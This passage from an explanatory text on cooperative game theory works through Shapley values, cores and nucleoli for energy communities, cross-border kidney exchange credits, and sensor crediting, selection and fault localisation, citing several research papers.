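and the smallest flat overcharge per group that would do so is (n − 1)/n times that amount. For the three towns, the formulas give 132 − 216/2 = 24 and 2/3 × 24 = 16. These match the earlier results because a game with three members has no other groups to check.

With twenty farms, the formula requires 21 routes instead of more than a million. The result is a lower limit on the subsidy needed to satisfy every group, since groups of intermediate size may still object. Real deliveries are also more complicated, with several clients, delivery times and a vehicle of limited size. Some farmers might skip the shared depot if they left, which would change their group's cost. The association and the local government have used the results as a basis for discussion.

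## Worked examples: dividing the gains from pooled energy and kidney exchange

A community that pools electricity can include a member who costs the others more than it contributes, so its core can be empty simply because the community is too large. The three towns don't have this problem, because no plan is cheaper than their joint one. Countries that pool kidney patients have a different problem, because they cannot pay one another or split a transplant.

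### How an energy community works

Households with solar panels can sell spare power to the grid, but the grid pays them less than it charges their neighbours. Neighbours can therefore gain by sharing power directly, and some governments, including Italy's, reward them for it. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) models a community that shares power in this way as a game. The players are the users, who produce or consume power, and an aggregator, a company that manages the exchanges between them.

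A group's worth is what its users gain by sharing power instead of acting separately, minus a joining fee for each user. Sharing requires an aggregator and at least two users, so any other group is worth 0.

Bigi and colleagues prove that the core is non-empty exactly when no group containing the aggregator is worth more than the whole community. Each member is worth 0 alone, so a stable division gives nobody a negative share, and no group receives more than the community's total. If some group is worth more than that total, it could do better alone, so no division is stable. If no group is worth more, giving the whole total to the aggregator is stable. Every group with the aggregator then receives at least its worth, and every other group receives 0, which is all it could get alone.

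This division is stable, but it gives the users no reason to join. Bigi and colleagues call it extremely unfair and consider the least core instead. When the core is non-empty, the least core keeps every group as far above its own worth as possible.

Without joining fees, the core is never empty, because extra users can always operate separately without making the others worse off. With fees, it is non-empty if the total fees of any set of users are no more than what those users add to everyone else's gains.

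Paying the aggregator well can help keep the users together. In one of the paper's examples, two producers can supply 4 and 7 units, two consumers can take 4 and 6, each shared unit is worth 1, and there are no fees. The community earns 10. If the four users take 2.5 each and the aggregator gets nothing, the larger producer and the larger consumer receive 5 between them, but they could earn 6 by leaving with the aggregator. If all five members take 2 each, those three already receive 6 and gain nothing by leaving.

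### A producer who costs more than it brings

In another example, producers 1, 2 and 3 can supply 1, 2 and 3 units, one consumer can take 5.5, and every user pays a joining fee c. The whole community is worth 5.5 − 4c, or 5 − 3c without producer 1. When c exceeds 0.5, the smaller group is worth more and the core is empty.

If the fee is 1, the whole community is worth 1.5, but without producer 1 it is worth 2. Since the Shapley value is additive, we can divide the gains and the fees separately.

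| | Aggregator | Producer 1 | Producer 2 | Producer 3 | Consumer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gains | 1.900 | 0.233 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 1.900 | 5.5 |
| Share of the fees | −1.800 | −0.550 | −0.550 | −0.550 | −0.550 | −4 |
| Shapley value | 0.100 | −0.317 | 0.017 | 0.350 | 1.350 | 1.5 |

The aggregator bears the largest share of the fees because nobody pays a fee until it joins. If it joins third, fourth or fifth, it triggers two, three or four fees at once.

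With a fee of c = 1, producer 1 would have to pay 0.317 to belong to the community. Its share of the gains is 0.233 and its share of the fees is 0.55c, so its Shapley value is negative when c exceeds about 0.42. When c is between 0.42 and 0.5, stable divisions exist, but the Shapley value is not one of them because producer 1 would do better by staying out.

With a fee of 1, producer 1's objection to the Shapley division is 0.317. The other four members receive 1.817 but could earn 2 on their own, so their objection is 0.183. These two objections add up to 0.5 under any division, so the largest objection can't fall below 0.25. It reaches 0.25 in the least core, where producer 1 pays 0.25. Bigi and colleagues show that whenever the core of such a community is empty, the largest objection is at least half the gap in value between the most valuable group and the whole community, but the least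 core keeps it below the full gap.

### Leaving the producer out

The consumer can take 5.5 units, and producers 2 and 3 already supply 5, so producer 1 adds only half a unit for a fee of 1. Producer 1 would refuse to pay to join, and the other four have no reason to subsidise it, so the sensible remedy is to exclude it.

| Division | Aggregator | Producer 1 | Producer 2 | Producer 3 | Consumer | Total |
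|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, everyone joins | 0.100 | −0.317 | 0.017 | 0.350 | 1.350 | 1.5 |
| Nucleolus, everyone joins | 0.458 | −0.250 | 0.375 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, producer 1 stays out | 0.417 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 1.083 | 2 |
| Shapley value, groups can turn users away | 0.583 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 2 |

The third row is in the core of the smaller game, and no group that brings producer 1 back could do better. But the consumer gets 0.267 less than in the first row, although the total is higher. It loses 0.233 because it has one fewer supplier and another 0.033 because fewer users share the fees. The aggregator and the two remaining producers gain 0.45 between them, so they can compensate the consumer and still be better off.

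The consumer's large share in the first and third rows also depends on groups that nobody would form. Without a customer, the aggregator and the three producers would pay three fees for nothing, so their group is worth −3. A consumer who joins them raises the worth to 1.5 and gets credit for adding 4.5. If groups can turn users away before anyone pays a fee, no group is worth less than 0, and producer 1 adds nothing to any group. Producer 1 then gets 0, as the last row shows, and the consumer gets only 0.583. The negative worths make sense only if users have to pay before they know who else is joining.

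In this model, leaving members out can always restore stability, because no other group can do better if the most valuable group forms and the aggregator takes everything. A stable division may still be harsh on users. In an example with six users, the whole community is worth 5, but it is worth 6 without users 2 and 4, and also 6 without users 3 and 5. If users 2 and 4 stay out, the aggregator and users 1 and 6 could still earn 6 by replacing users 3 and 5 with users 2 and 4. A stable division must therefore give the whole 6 to the aggregator and users 1 and 6, so users 3 and 5 belong to the community but gain nothing.

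### Ten households in Amsterdam

The households in *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* agree a day ahead how much power to trade with each other. The next day, some have less power than they promised and others have more. The study compares ways of settling these differences, using one day of data from ten Amsterdam households.

In one time slot, the grid sold power at 10.95 per unit and bought it at 4.45. Four households were short by a total of 3.20 units, and five had a total surplus of 4.59. If they settle together, the surplus covers the shortage, which saves 6.50 on each of the 3.20 units, or about 20.8. Joining the pool is free, and the paper proves that the core is never empty. The paper also compares the Shapley value and the nucleolus with a simpler proportional rule, which prices the power that households exchange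 at the rate agreed the day before.

| Rule | Gain to households short of power | Gain to households with a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Nucleolus | 20.8 | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 0 | 20.8 |

The nucleolus gives almost all the gain to the households that are short, because there is more surplus than they need and the households with a surplus compete to sell it, like the two camera companies that undercut each other. The proportional rule gives the gain to the households with a surplus instead. The agreed rate in this slot happened to equal the grid's price of 10.95, so the households that were short saved nothing.

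The Shapley value was outside the core in every slot of the day in which some households were short and others had a surplus. In those slots, about 20 per cent of groups received less under the Shapley value than they could have earned by settling separately, compared with about 32 per cent under the proportional rule and none under the nucleolus.

However, the Shapley value spread the gains most evenly. It gave households more than they would have had alone in 99.6 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for the proportional rule and 30 per cent for the nucleolus. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households gain equally and close to 1 when one household gets all the gains, was 0.63 for the Shapley value, 0.72 for the proportional rule and 0.81 for the nucleolus.

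A community that uses the nucleolus also has to decide how often to settle. One household's bill for the day was 143.19 when the researchers applied the nucleolus to each time slot and added the results, but 153.51 when they applied it once to the day's totals. With the Shapley value, the bill was 131.56 either way.

The Shapley value's instability may matter less than these results suggest. The households have contracts for the day, so nobody can leave over one bad hour. A household with a surplus in one hour may also be short in the next. A test of whether a group would want to leave should cover months of settlements, but these data cover only ten households for one day.

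### Setting targets for kidney exchange

The first cross-border kidney exchange took place in 2016, between Austria and the Czech Republic. Italy, Spain and Portugal began to cooperate in 2018, and Swedish and Danish transplant centres followed in 2019. European programmes usually search for swaps every three months and aim for as many transplants as possible in each round. Often several sets of swaps reach that maximum, and the choice between them can affect which countries' patients receive kidneys.

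Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes*, study a credit system for choosing among them. The members of the game are the countries, and a group's worth is the number of transplants it could arrange by itself. In each round, the programme works through these steps:

1. It divides the maximum number of transplants among the countries with an index such as the Shapley value.
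2. It adds each country's credit from earlier rounds, which gives the country's target.
3. Among all the ways to reach the maximum, it chooses the one closest to the targets.
4. It carries the difference between each country's target and its actual number of transplants forward as a new credit, which is negative if the country received more than its target.

An example from the paper has three countries. In round 1, country 2 has two patients who could swap with each other. One of them could also swap with a patient in country 1, and the other with a patient in country 3. The only way to help all four patients is to use both international swaps. In round 2, each country has one patient, and country 1's patient can swap with either of the others.

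| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: Shapley value and target | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| Round 1: transplants | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit carried forward | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Round 2: Shapley value | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Round 2: target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2: transplants | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Country 2 could have arranged one swap by itself, so the Shapley value gives it more than it received in round 1. In round 2, its credit determines which of two equally good swaps goes ahead, and all the credits return to zero.

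Credits can't always be settled. Country 1 is a veto member in round 2, because no swap is possible without it. The core and the nucleolus therefore give it both transplants, but it has only one patient. If every later round looked the same, its credit would grow by one transplant per round, and the programme could never settle it. The same would happen under the Shapley value, but the credit would grow by only a third of a transplant per round.

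### Simulations with up to fifteen countries

To see whether this happens in realistic pools, Benedek and colleagues simulated programmes of 4 to 15 countries over 24 quarterly rounds. They used 100 artificial pools of about 2,000 patients with their donors, roughly a quarter of them present at the start. Patients without a swap after a year left the programme. They allowed only two-way swaps, as French and Hungarian law requires. They set targets with six rules, including the Shapley value, the normalised Banzhaf index and the nucleolus, and measured how far the countries' transplants were from their targets over the whole six years.

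When the programme chose any set of swaps that reached the maximum, without regard to the targets, the deviations from the targets added up to more than 13.8 per cent of all transplants. With 15 countries of equal size, using credits and choosing the available set of swaps closest to the targets reduced this to 0.52 per cent for both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, or about 6 transplants out of 1,200. The other rules deviated by at most 1.23 per cent. When countries differed in size, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index were still the closest, at 0.55 and 0.54 per cent. Credits did not keep growing in any simulation.

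Much of the improvement came from how the programme defined "closest". Minimising the largest miss, then the next largest, and so on, reduced the total miss by up to 54 per cent compared with minimising only the largest. It did not reduce the number of transplants and took hardly any extra computing time.

Benedek and colleagues also tried adding the credits to the countries' worths before computing the index. Of the six rules, this affects only the Banzhaf index, because the added credits change its rescaling. The index's average miss fell slightly, to 0.48 per cent.

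These percentages compare the results under each rule with that rule's own targets. They show that a programme can meet the Shapley value's targets, but not that those targets are fairer than the nucleolus's. Since the results under all six rules are close to their targets, countries can choose the rule whose reasoning they find easiest to accept.

Pooling increased the number of transplants over the separate total by about 9 per cent with 4 countries and by 186 per cent with 15. The gain with 15 countries was larger partly because the same 2,000 patients were split among more countries, which left each with a smaller pool of its own.

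The core was never empty when the researchers added up the worths over all 24 rounds. With Shapley targets, every group of countries received, on average across the simulations, at least 50 more transplants than it could have arranged alone. The nucleolus raised this margin only to 53. In 0.04 per cent of single rounds, however, the game failed a condition that every game with a non-empty core meets, so the core was empty in at least that share of rounds. Adding up rounds helps because rounds in which the total exceeds the groups' claims can offset a round in which it falls slightly short. A country that judges the programme over several years therefore has less reason to leave than one that judges each round separately.

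### Why longer cycles guarantee a core

With two-way swaps, the core can be empty because someone may be left out. For example, if any two of three patients could swap donors, each possible swap leaves the third patient without a kidney. If the three can exchange in a cycle, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient and the third donor to the first patient. Each patient then receives one transplant, which is a stable division.

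*Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes When Cycle Length Is Unbounded* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2023) proves that the core is never empty if cycles can be of any length. The proof first treats each patient, together with their donor, as a separate member. Earlier work had shown that this game, called a permutation game, always has a stable division. Adding up the shares of each country's patients then gives a stable division among countries, because merging members cannot make a non-empty core empty.

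The permutation game has a core because patients and donors can be treated as two separate sides, like buyers and sellers in a market, and games of that kind always have a stable division. Any set of cycles matches donors with patients, where matching a patient with their own donor means that neither takes part. Conversely, every complete matching of donors with patients breaks up into cycles, since each donor who gives belongs to a patient who receives. Linear programming gives each donor and each patient a value, such that any compatible donor and patient are together worth at least one transplant and all the values add up to the maximum number of transplants. A patient's share is their own value plus their donor's. No group could arrange more transplants on its own than its members' shares add up to.

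This argument fails for two-way swaps. If my donor gives to your patient, your donor must give to mine, so the programme can't match donors and patients independently.

Cycles of unlimited length also produced 46 per cent more transplants on average than two-way swaps in the 2023 simulations. But some of these cycles were very long, especially in the first round. Hospitals carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Programmes therefore usually limit cycles to between two and five patients.

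Unlimited cycles also make the targets harder to meet. Finding the set of cycles closest to the targets is NP-hard, even if no country has more than two patients, whereas a fast method exists for two-way swaps. Benedek and colleagues could still simulate up to ten countries with general-purpose software. The version of the Banzhaf index that includes the credits in the worths came closest to its targets, with an average miss of at most 0.90 per cent.

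### Restoring the core with altruistic donors

A stable division may give a country 8/3 transplants, but hospitals can perform only whole ones, and nobody may pay for a kidney. The guarantee for unlimited cycles applies to fractional shares, which credits can approximate over several rounds. In *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors*, Csáji and Nguyen (2026) study whether the transplants in a single round are stable. In their version of the core, a group of hospitals or countries leaves only if every member would get more transplants.

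This condition is easier to meet when three countries have one patient each and can only swap in pairs. The swap is stable because the two countries that receive a kidney have nothing to gain by leaving. But because kidneys can't be divided, a stable exchange is sometimes impossible, even with cycles of any length. Csáji and Nguyen construct an example with five organisations in a ring. Neighbours can run a good exchange together, but each organisation can take part in only one such exchange at a time, so one is always left out and can offer a neighbour a better exchange. A single cycle would include all five, but it gives two neighbours less than they could get from an exchange of their own.

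Their remedy uses altruistic donors, people who offer a kidney without having a patient who needs one. If such a donor registers with the common programme, the programme can give the extra kidney to a patient whose country might otherwise leave. A group that leaves loses access to these donors. The extra kidney therefore works like an outside subsidy, provided as a transplant instead of money.

In one kidney exchange example, three organisations can only use two-way swaps, and at least five of their patients must go without a kidney. An organisation acting alone would leave three of its patients without one, and any two acting together would leave two. However the programme divides the five among the organisations, some group can do better by leaving. Adding one altruistic donor reduces the number to four, with two patients from one organisation and one from each of the others going without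 a kidney. No group can then do better by leaving. For two organisations to both improve on this, they would have to leave at most one patient without a kidney between them, and they can't leave fewer than two.

In the worst case, the number of extra donors needed grows in proportion to the number of patients. But if compatibility between patients and donors is random, with probabilities that depend on factors such as blood type, the number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the pool. For two-way swaps, it is never more than the number of rings with an odd number of patients, where no patient in one ring could swap with a patient in another. An odd ring causes the same problem as the three-patient example, where somebody is always left over.

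Csáji and Nguyen then tested the idea on 1,440 simulated pools. In all but one, they found a stable set of exchanges that achieved the maximum number of transplants without extra donors, and two extra donors were enough in the remaining pool. Programmes normally choose exchanges by medical and practical priorities, such as short cycles and patients who are hard to match, and don't look for stability. When the simulation followed such priorities, the chosen exchange was unstable in up to 35 per cent of pools, depending on the setting. Between zero and three extra donors restored stability, with an average of at most 1.25 in any setting.

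In almost every pool, a programme could also remove the problem by choosing a stable exchange that already existed, but it might have to give up some of its medical priorities, which extra donors would let it keep. About 300 to 400 altruistic donors come forward each year in the United States, so a programme that needs one or two per round could plausibly find them if enough register with the common programme instead of a single hospital. Credits and extra donors can also be combined, since credits compensate a country in later rounds and donors help patients in the current one.

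## Worked example: crediting and choosing sensors

Sensors, unlike towns or countries, cannot leave an arrangement. An engineer may still want to divide the credit for their joint result, for instance to see which ones justify their cost, or may have to decide which ones to keep. These are separate problems, and a rule that divides credit well can lead to a poor choice of which sensors to keep.

### Splitting each zone

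Four sensors watch a site with four zones. Sensors 1, 2 and 3 cover zone A, worth 12, and sensors 1 and 2 cover zone B, worth 6. Only sensor 3 covers zone C, worth 8, and only sensor 4 covers zone D, worth 4. The worth of a group of sensors is the total value of the zones that at least one of them covers, so all four together are worth 30.

Since the Shapley value is additive, we can treat each zone as a separate game. In the game for zone A, whichever of sensors 1, 2 and 3 joins first adds 12, and the other two add nothing. The three are equally likely to join first, so each gets 4. In general, k sensors that cover the same zone each get 1/k of its value.

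The Banzhaf calculation also works zone by zone. If k sensors cover a zone, one of them adds it to a group only if none of the other k − 1 is already in the group. Each of the others is equally likely to be in or out, so the chance of this is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. For zone A the chance is 1/4, and each of the three sensors covering it gets 3.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
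| Worth alone | 18 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 7 | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 6 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 27 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to 30 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 12.22 | 4.44 | 30 |
| Loss if the sensor is removed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Rescaling the Banzhaf values credits sensor 4 with 4.44, although the sensor only covers a zone worth 4. The Shapley value is therefore the better choice for dividing the 30.

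The same shortcut works on networks. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which a group of points covers itself and its direct neighbours. A point with d neighbours is then a zone that d + 1 points cover, and each of them gets 1/(d + 1) for it. If a hub has four neighbours with no other links, the hub gets 1/5 for itself and 1/2 for each neighbour, or 2.2 in all, and each neighbour gets 0.7. Counting neighbours can miss differences that the Shapley value captures. In one of the paper's networks, two points have five neighbours each, but the Shapley value ranks one higher because it is the only link to two other points. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, the exact formula was about 1,600 times faster than random sampling with a 10 per cent margin of error.

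### Why overlap empties the core

A stable division would have to give each sensor at least its worth alone. Those worths add up to 60, but there are only 30 to divide, because the sum counts zone A three times and zone B twice. In any game of this kind, the core is empty whenever two sensors cover the same valuable zone, since the separate worths then add up to more than the total. Without any overlap, the only stable division credits each sensor with its own zones.

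The arithmetic is the same as for the runway, where the aircraft that need a stretch split its cost equally, and that division was always stable. But the runway figures are costs, so a group objects if it pays more than it would alone. The sensor figures are gains, so a group objects if it receives less than it would cover alone, and the Shapley value never gives it more than that.

As with the two cameras, a positive objection is no threat when the sensors cannot leave. Sensors 1 and 2 could never both collect their 18, because it comes from the same two zones. A more useful check on a division of credit is that a group should get no more than it would cover alone and no less than the site would lose without it. Sensors 1 and 2 pass this check, because their Shapley values add up to 14, which is between the 6 the site would lose without them and the 18 they would cover alone.

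The Shapley value passes this check in every coverage game. For each zone, a group gets nothing if it contains none of the zone's sensors, the full value if it contains all of them, and part of it otherwise. The raw Banzhaf values fail because they give sensors 1, 2 and 3 a total of 23, although the site would lose 26 without them.

The core becomes relevant again if a different firm owns each sensor and the firms sell their coverage to the site's owner. As with the two camera companies, no group is then worth anything without the owner. The core of this larger game is not empty. It gives each firm at most what the site would lose without its sensor, which is 0, 0, 8 and 4 for sensors 1 to 4, so the owner keeps at least 18. A single firm that owned sensors 1 and 2 could demand up to 6. Paying the firms by Shapley value instead would give them a reason to install duplicates, which would make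 it harder to get the division accepted.

### Choosing three sensors out of four

Suppose the engineer can keep only three sensors. Sensors 3, 1 and 2 have the highest Shapley values but together cover only 26, while sensors 1, 3 and 4 cover all 30. Sensor 4 has the lowest Shapley value, but removing it leaves zone D uncovered, while removing sensor 1 loses no coverage. The Shapley values also change once a sensor is removed. Without sensor 1, sensor 2's value rises from 7 to 12.

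Using the credits more cleverly would not help, because they stay the same even if a zone counts only when every sensor that covers it is working, as when a location has to be calculated from several readings. The sensors on a zone are still interchangeable, so the Shapley value still splits the zone's value equally among them. The raw Banzhaf values are also unchanged, because a sensor now completes a zone only if all the others covering it are in the group, which again has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

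| | One sensor per zone is enough | Each zone needs all its sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7, 7, 12, 4 | 7, 7, 12, 4 |
| Raw Banzhaf values | 6, 6, 11, 4 | 6, 6, 11, 4 |
| Worth of sensors 1, 2 and 3 | 26 | 26 |
| Worth of sensors 1, 3 and 4 | 30 | 12 |
| Core | Empty | Not empty |

The credits are the same in both cases, but the best three sensors are different. A method that uses only the credits therefore cannot choose correctly in both, whichever of the two indices it uses.

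Statisticians meet the same problem when they choose variables for a model. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three variables in a chain. The second is the first plus random noise, the third is the second plus more noise, and the outcome is the third plus more noise. Once the third variable is known, the other two explain nothing more about the outcome. The variables explain variances of 1, 2 and 3 alone and 3 together, and their Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The first two get credit for the orders in which they join before the third.

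A better approach is to build the set one sensor at a time, always adding the one that helps most given those already chosen. Sensor 3 comes first because it covers 20. Sensor 1 or 2 would then add 6 and sensor 4 would add 4, so the engineer takes sensor 1. Sensor 2 now adds nothing, so sensor 4 is the third choice, and the set covers 30. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this method reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible worth, provided that adding a sensor never lowers the worth and that a sensor's contribution never grows as the set gets larger. Coverage games meet both conditions.

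Step-by-step choice can still miss the best set. Suppose sensor P covers two zones worth 4 each. Sensors Q and R each cover a different one of these zones, plus a separate zone worth 3. With money for two sensors, the step-by-step method picks P first, which covers 8, then adds Q or R for a total of 11. Q and R together would cover 14. The Shapley values of P, Q and R are 4, 5 and 5, so ranking by Shapley value picks the best pair. Both methods take little computation here, so an engineer can try both and keep the better set.

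When only a few sensors are to be chosen, it may be possible to score every set directly. *Cooperative Game Theory and Its Application in Localization Algorithms* (Hadzic, Mumtaz and Rodriguez, 2013) does this for devices that find their position from their distances to at least three reference points. The score rises with accuracy and falls with communication distance. In simulations with 10, 15 and 20 available points, the best-scoring sets of three gave more accurate positions than random sets. Random choice is a weak baseline, but the search is small, since 10 points form 120 sets of three and 30 points form 4,060.

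### Recovering a hidden state

Control systems often have to work out quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as a vehicle's speed from a series of positions. Engineers call the unknown quantities the state, and the state is observable if the readings over some period are enough to determine its initial value. Ravindra (2025), in *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values*, divides the credit for observability among the sensors.

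The main example has three quantities that behave like position, speed and acceleration. At each step, position grows by the speed and speed grows by the acceleration, which stays constant. Sensor 1 measures position, sensor 2 speed, sensor 3 position plus speed, and sensor 4 acceleration. Each takes ten readings. Position plus speed is the position one step later, so sensor 3's readings are always one step ahead of sensor 1's.

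To score a group of sensors, we add up the squares of all the readings that a starting state x would produce. If the sum is zero for some nonzero x, the sensors cannot tell x from the zero state, so the state is not observable. The sum equals x′Wx, where W is a matrix called the observability Gramian. A group's W is the sum of its sensors' own matrices Wᵢ, which makes the game easy to analyse.

Ravindra uses two measures of W. The trace adds up the sums of squares for three starting states, each with one quantity set to 1 and the others to 0. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest sum of squares that any starting state of length 1 can produce, so it describes the start hardest to detect. The last row of the table gives a stable division, which Ravindra does not calculate.

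| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, alone | 3,187 | 295 | 5,312 | 10 | 8,804 |
| Trace, Shapley value | 3,187 | 295 | 5,312 | 10 | 8,804 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, alone | 1.392 | 0 | 0.641 | 0 | 2.033 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, Shapley value | 1.513 | 0.231 | 0.709 | 0.024 | 2.477 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, a stable division | 1.471 | 0.326 | 0.646 | 0.034 | 2.477 |

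The trace of a sum of matrices is the sum of their traces, so a sensor adds its own trace to any group it joins, and that is its Shapley value. Giving each sensor its own trace is also the only division in the core, since each must get at least that much and the traces add up to the total.

Ravindra prefers the smallest eigenvalue because a sensor can have a large trace and still miss part of the state. Sensor 2 has a trace of 295, but its smallest eigenvalue is 0 because it can never reveal the position. Which sensor matters most also depends on the measure. Sensor 3 has the largest trace because its readings are larger numbers, but sensor 1 is more than twice as good at detecting the starting state that is hardest to detect.

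When the smallest eigenvalue measures the value of a group of sensors, the core is never empty. One stable division gives sensor i the amount u′Wᵢu, where u is the starting state of length 1 that is hardest to detect when all the sensors are working. This amount is the sum of the squares of sensor i's own readings from that start.

- These amounts add up to u′Wu, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix and so the total to be divided.
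- A group's worth is the lowest sum of squares that its readings can produce from any start. That is at most the sum they produce from u, which is what the group receives.

In the example, u has a position of 0.94, a velocity of −0.33 and an acceleration of 0.06. The object moves back towards zero while slowing down, so its readings stay small. The division depends entirely on how well each sensor detects this one start. This is a narrow measure of merit, but it is enough for stability.

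The Shapley value is not in this core. It gives sensors 1, 2 and 4 a total of 1.768, but those three would score 1.824 without sensor 3. Sensor 3 adds 0.653 when it joins those three, but its Shapley value is 0.709 because it adds more to some smaller groups. For example, it adds 0.946 when it joins sensor 2 alone.

For choosing sensors, the Shapley values happen to work well in this example. Sensors 1 and 3 have the two highest values and are the best pair, and adding sensor 2 gives the best set of three. Ravindra notes that sensors 1 and 3 account for 90 per cent of the total credit, but on their own they reach only 2.090, or 84 per cent of the score of all four.

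Choosing sensors one at a time doesn't guarantee a good result with this measure, because a sensor can add more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Ravindra's other example has two constant quantities, a sensor that reads their sum and a sensor that reads their difference. Each sensor scores 0 alone, and together they score 20. The Shapley value gives each sensor 10, and any split of the 20 without negative shares is stable. A search that looks only one step ahead would find no gain from buying either sensor.

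Engineers also use the logarithm of the determinant of W. With this measure, each extra sensor helps less as the group grows. Ravindra leaves it out because it is undefined for groups that cannot observe the whole state. One way around this is to start from a rough prior estimate of the state and measure how much the sensors improve on it. The core is then empty whenever the sensors' information overlaps because, as with the zones, the separate improvements add up to more than the joint one.

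### Pairs of sensors that locate a target

A sensor that measures only the direction of a target gives a line on the map. Two sensors give two lines, which fix the position well if they cross at a right angle and badly if they are nearly parallel. A common measure of accuracy is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much information the readings give about the position. For equally precise sensors at equal distances from a target on a flat map, this determinant is proportional to the sum, over all pairs of sensors, of sin² of the angle between their lines.

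Suppose three sensors see the target along lines at 0°, 60° and 90°. The pairs contribute 0.75 (0° and 60°), 1 (0° and 90°) and 0.25 (60° and 90°), for a total of 2. As with the three firms, the Shapley value splits each pair's contribution equally between its two members, so the sensors at 0°, 60° and 90° get 0.875, 0.5 and 0.625.

Ghassemi (2009), in *Sensor management with applications in localization and tracking*, considers a target that wants to avoid being found and can use a power index to work out which sensors are most informative. The family of indices considered treats all sensors alike and includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. For the determinant on a flat map, every index in the family ranks the sensors the same way, because each multiplies a sensor's pair contributions by the chance that the partner is already in the group, and that chance is the same for every partner.

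In a general pairwise game, members can also have a worth of their own. A group's worth is the sum of its members' own worths plus a term for each pair inside it, and a member's Shapley value is its own worth plus half the sum of its pair terms. Ghassemi and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *A cooperative game-theoretic measurement allocation algorithm for localization*, model the search for a target as such a game. Hadzic and colleagues note that the game needs one number per sensor and one per pair, so ten sensors need 55 numbers instead of 1,023. The network then repeatedly gives more measurements to the sensors with higher Shapley values. Ghassemi and Krishnamurthy prove that this improves the predicted accuracy, but not that it gives the best possible allocation.

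Pair terms can be negative when two sensors partly duplicate each other. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, show that the core is empty exactly when the members can be split into two groups such that the terms for all pairs with one member in each group add up to a negative number.

Under the Shapley value, each camp gets its own worth plus half of the terms that cross between the camps. If the crossing terms add up to a negative number for some split, the two camps' worths exceed the total, so no division can satisfy both. If the sum is never negative for any split, every camp gets at least its worth, so the Shapley value is stable.

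Take three sensors worth 10 each alone.

| Pair terms (1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3) | Total | Crossing terms for sensor 3 against the others | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −4, −1 | 31 | −5 | 11, 12.5, 7.5 | Empty |
| 6, −4, 5 | 37 | 1 | 11, 15.5, 10.5 | Not empty |

In the first row, sensor 3 is worth 10 alone and the other two are worth 26 together. These add up to 36, which is 5 more than all three sensors are worth. Each side's objection to the Shapley value is 2.5. In the second row, sensors 1 and 3 still interfere with each other, but sensor 2 works well enough with both to make up for it, so a negative pair term does not by itself empty the core.

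Deng and Papadimitriou also prove that in pairwise games the Shapley value is the nucleolus, even when the core is empty. The two can differ in games with terms for three members at once. Locating a target in three dimensions gives such a game, because the determinant is a sum over triples of sensors. The Shapley value is still easy to calculate, since each sensor gets a third of every term it appears in.

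There are 524,287 ways to split twenty sensors into two groups, and no known fast method always finds a negative split when one exists. If no pair term is negative, as with the angles, no split can be negative, so no search is needed.

### Finding the faulty sensor

Some engineers use the Shapley value to find which sensor is faulty or under attack. The worth of a group of sensors is a score for how suspicious their combined readings look, and the Shapley value divides the full group's score among the sensors. They flag a sensor if its share exceeds a threshold. A simpler test applies a threshold to each sensor's own score alone.

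*On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) compares the two tests. It scores a group of sensors by the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability density of their readings in normal operation, so unlikely readings score high. If the sensors' readings are independent, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, as with the trace, so each sensor's Shapley value is its own score and the two tests are the same. The simple test needs one detector per sensor, while the Shapley test needs one for every group, or about a million for twenty sensors.

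When two sensors are correlated, the Shapley test can flag a working sensor as faulty. In simulations where only sensor 2 was faulty, the probability that the test also flagged sensor 1 approached 1 as the fault grew. Suppose that both readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Sensor 1 reads 0, and a fault makes sensor 2 read 10. Leaving out constants, sensor 1 scores 0 alone, sensor 2 scores 50 alone, and the two together score 139, because the correlation makes such different readings unlikely. The Shapley value splits the extra 89 equally, which gives sensor 1 about 44 and sensor 2 about 94. Sensor 1's Shapley value grows with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault pushes it past any fixed threshold.

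Sensor 2 still has the larger share. With two members, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their separate worths, so an engineer who blames only the sensor with the highest share would blame the same one with either test.

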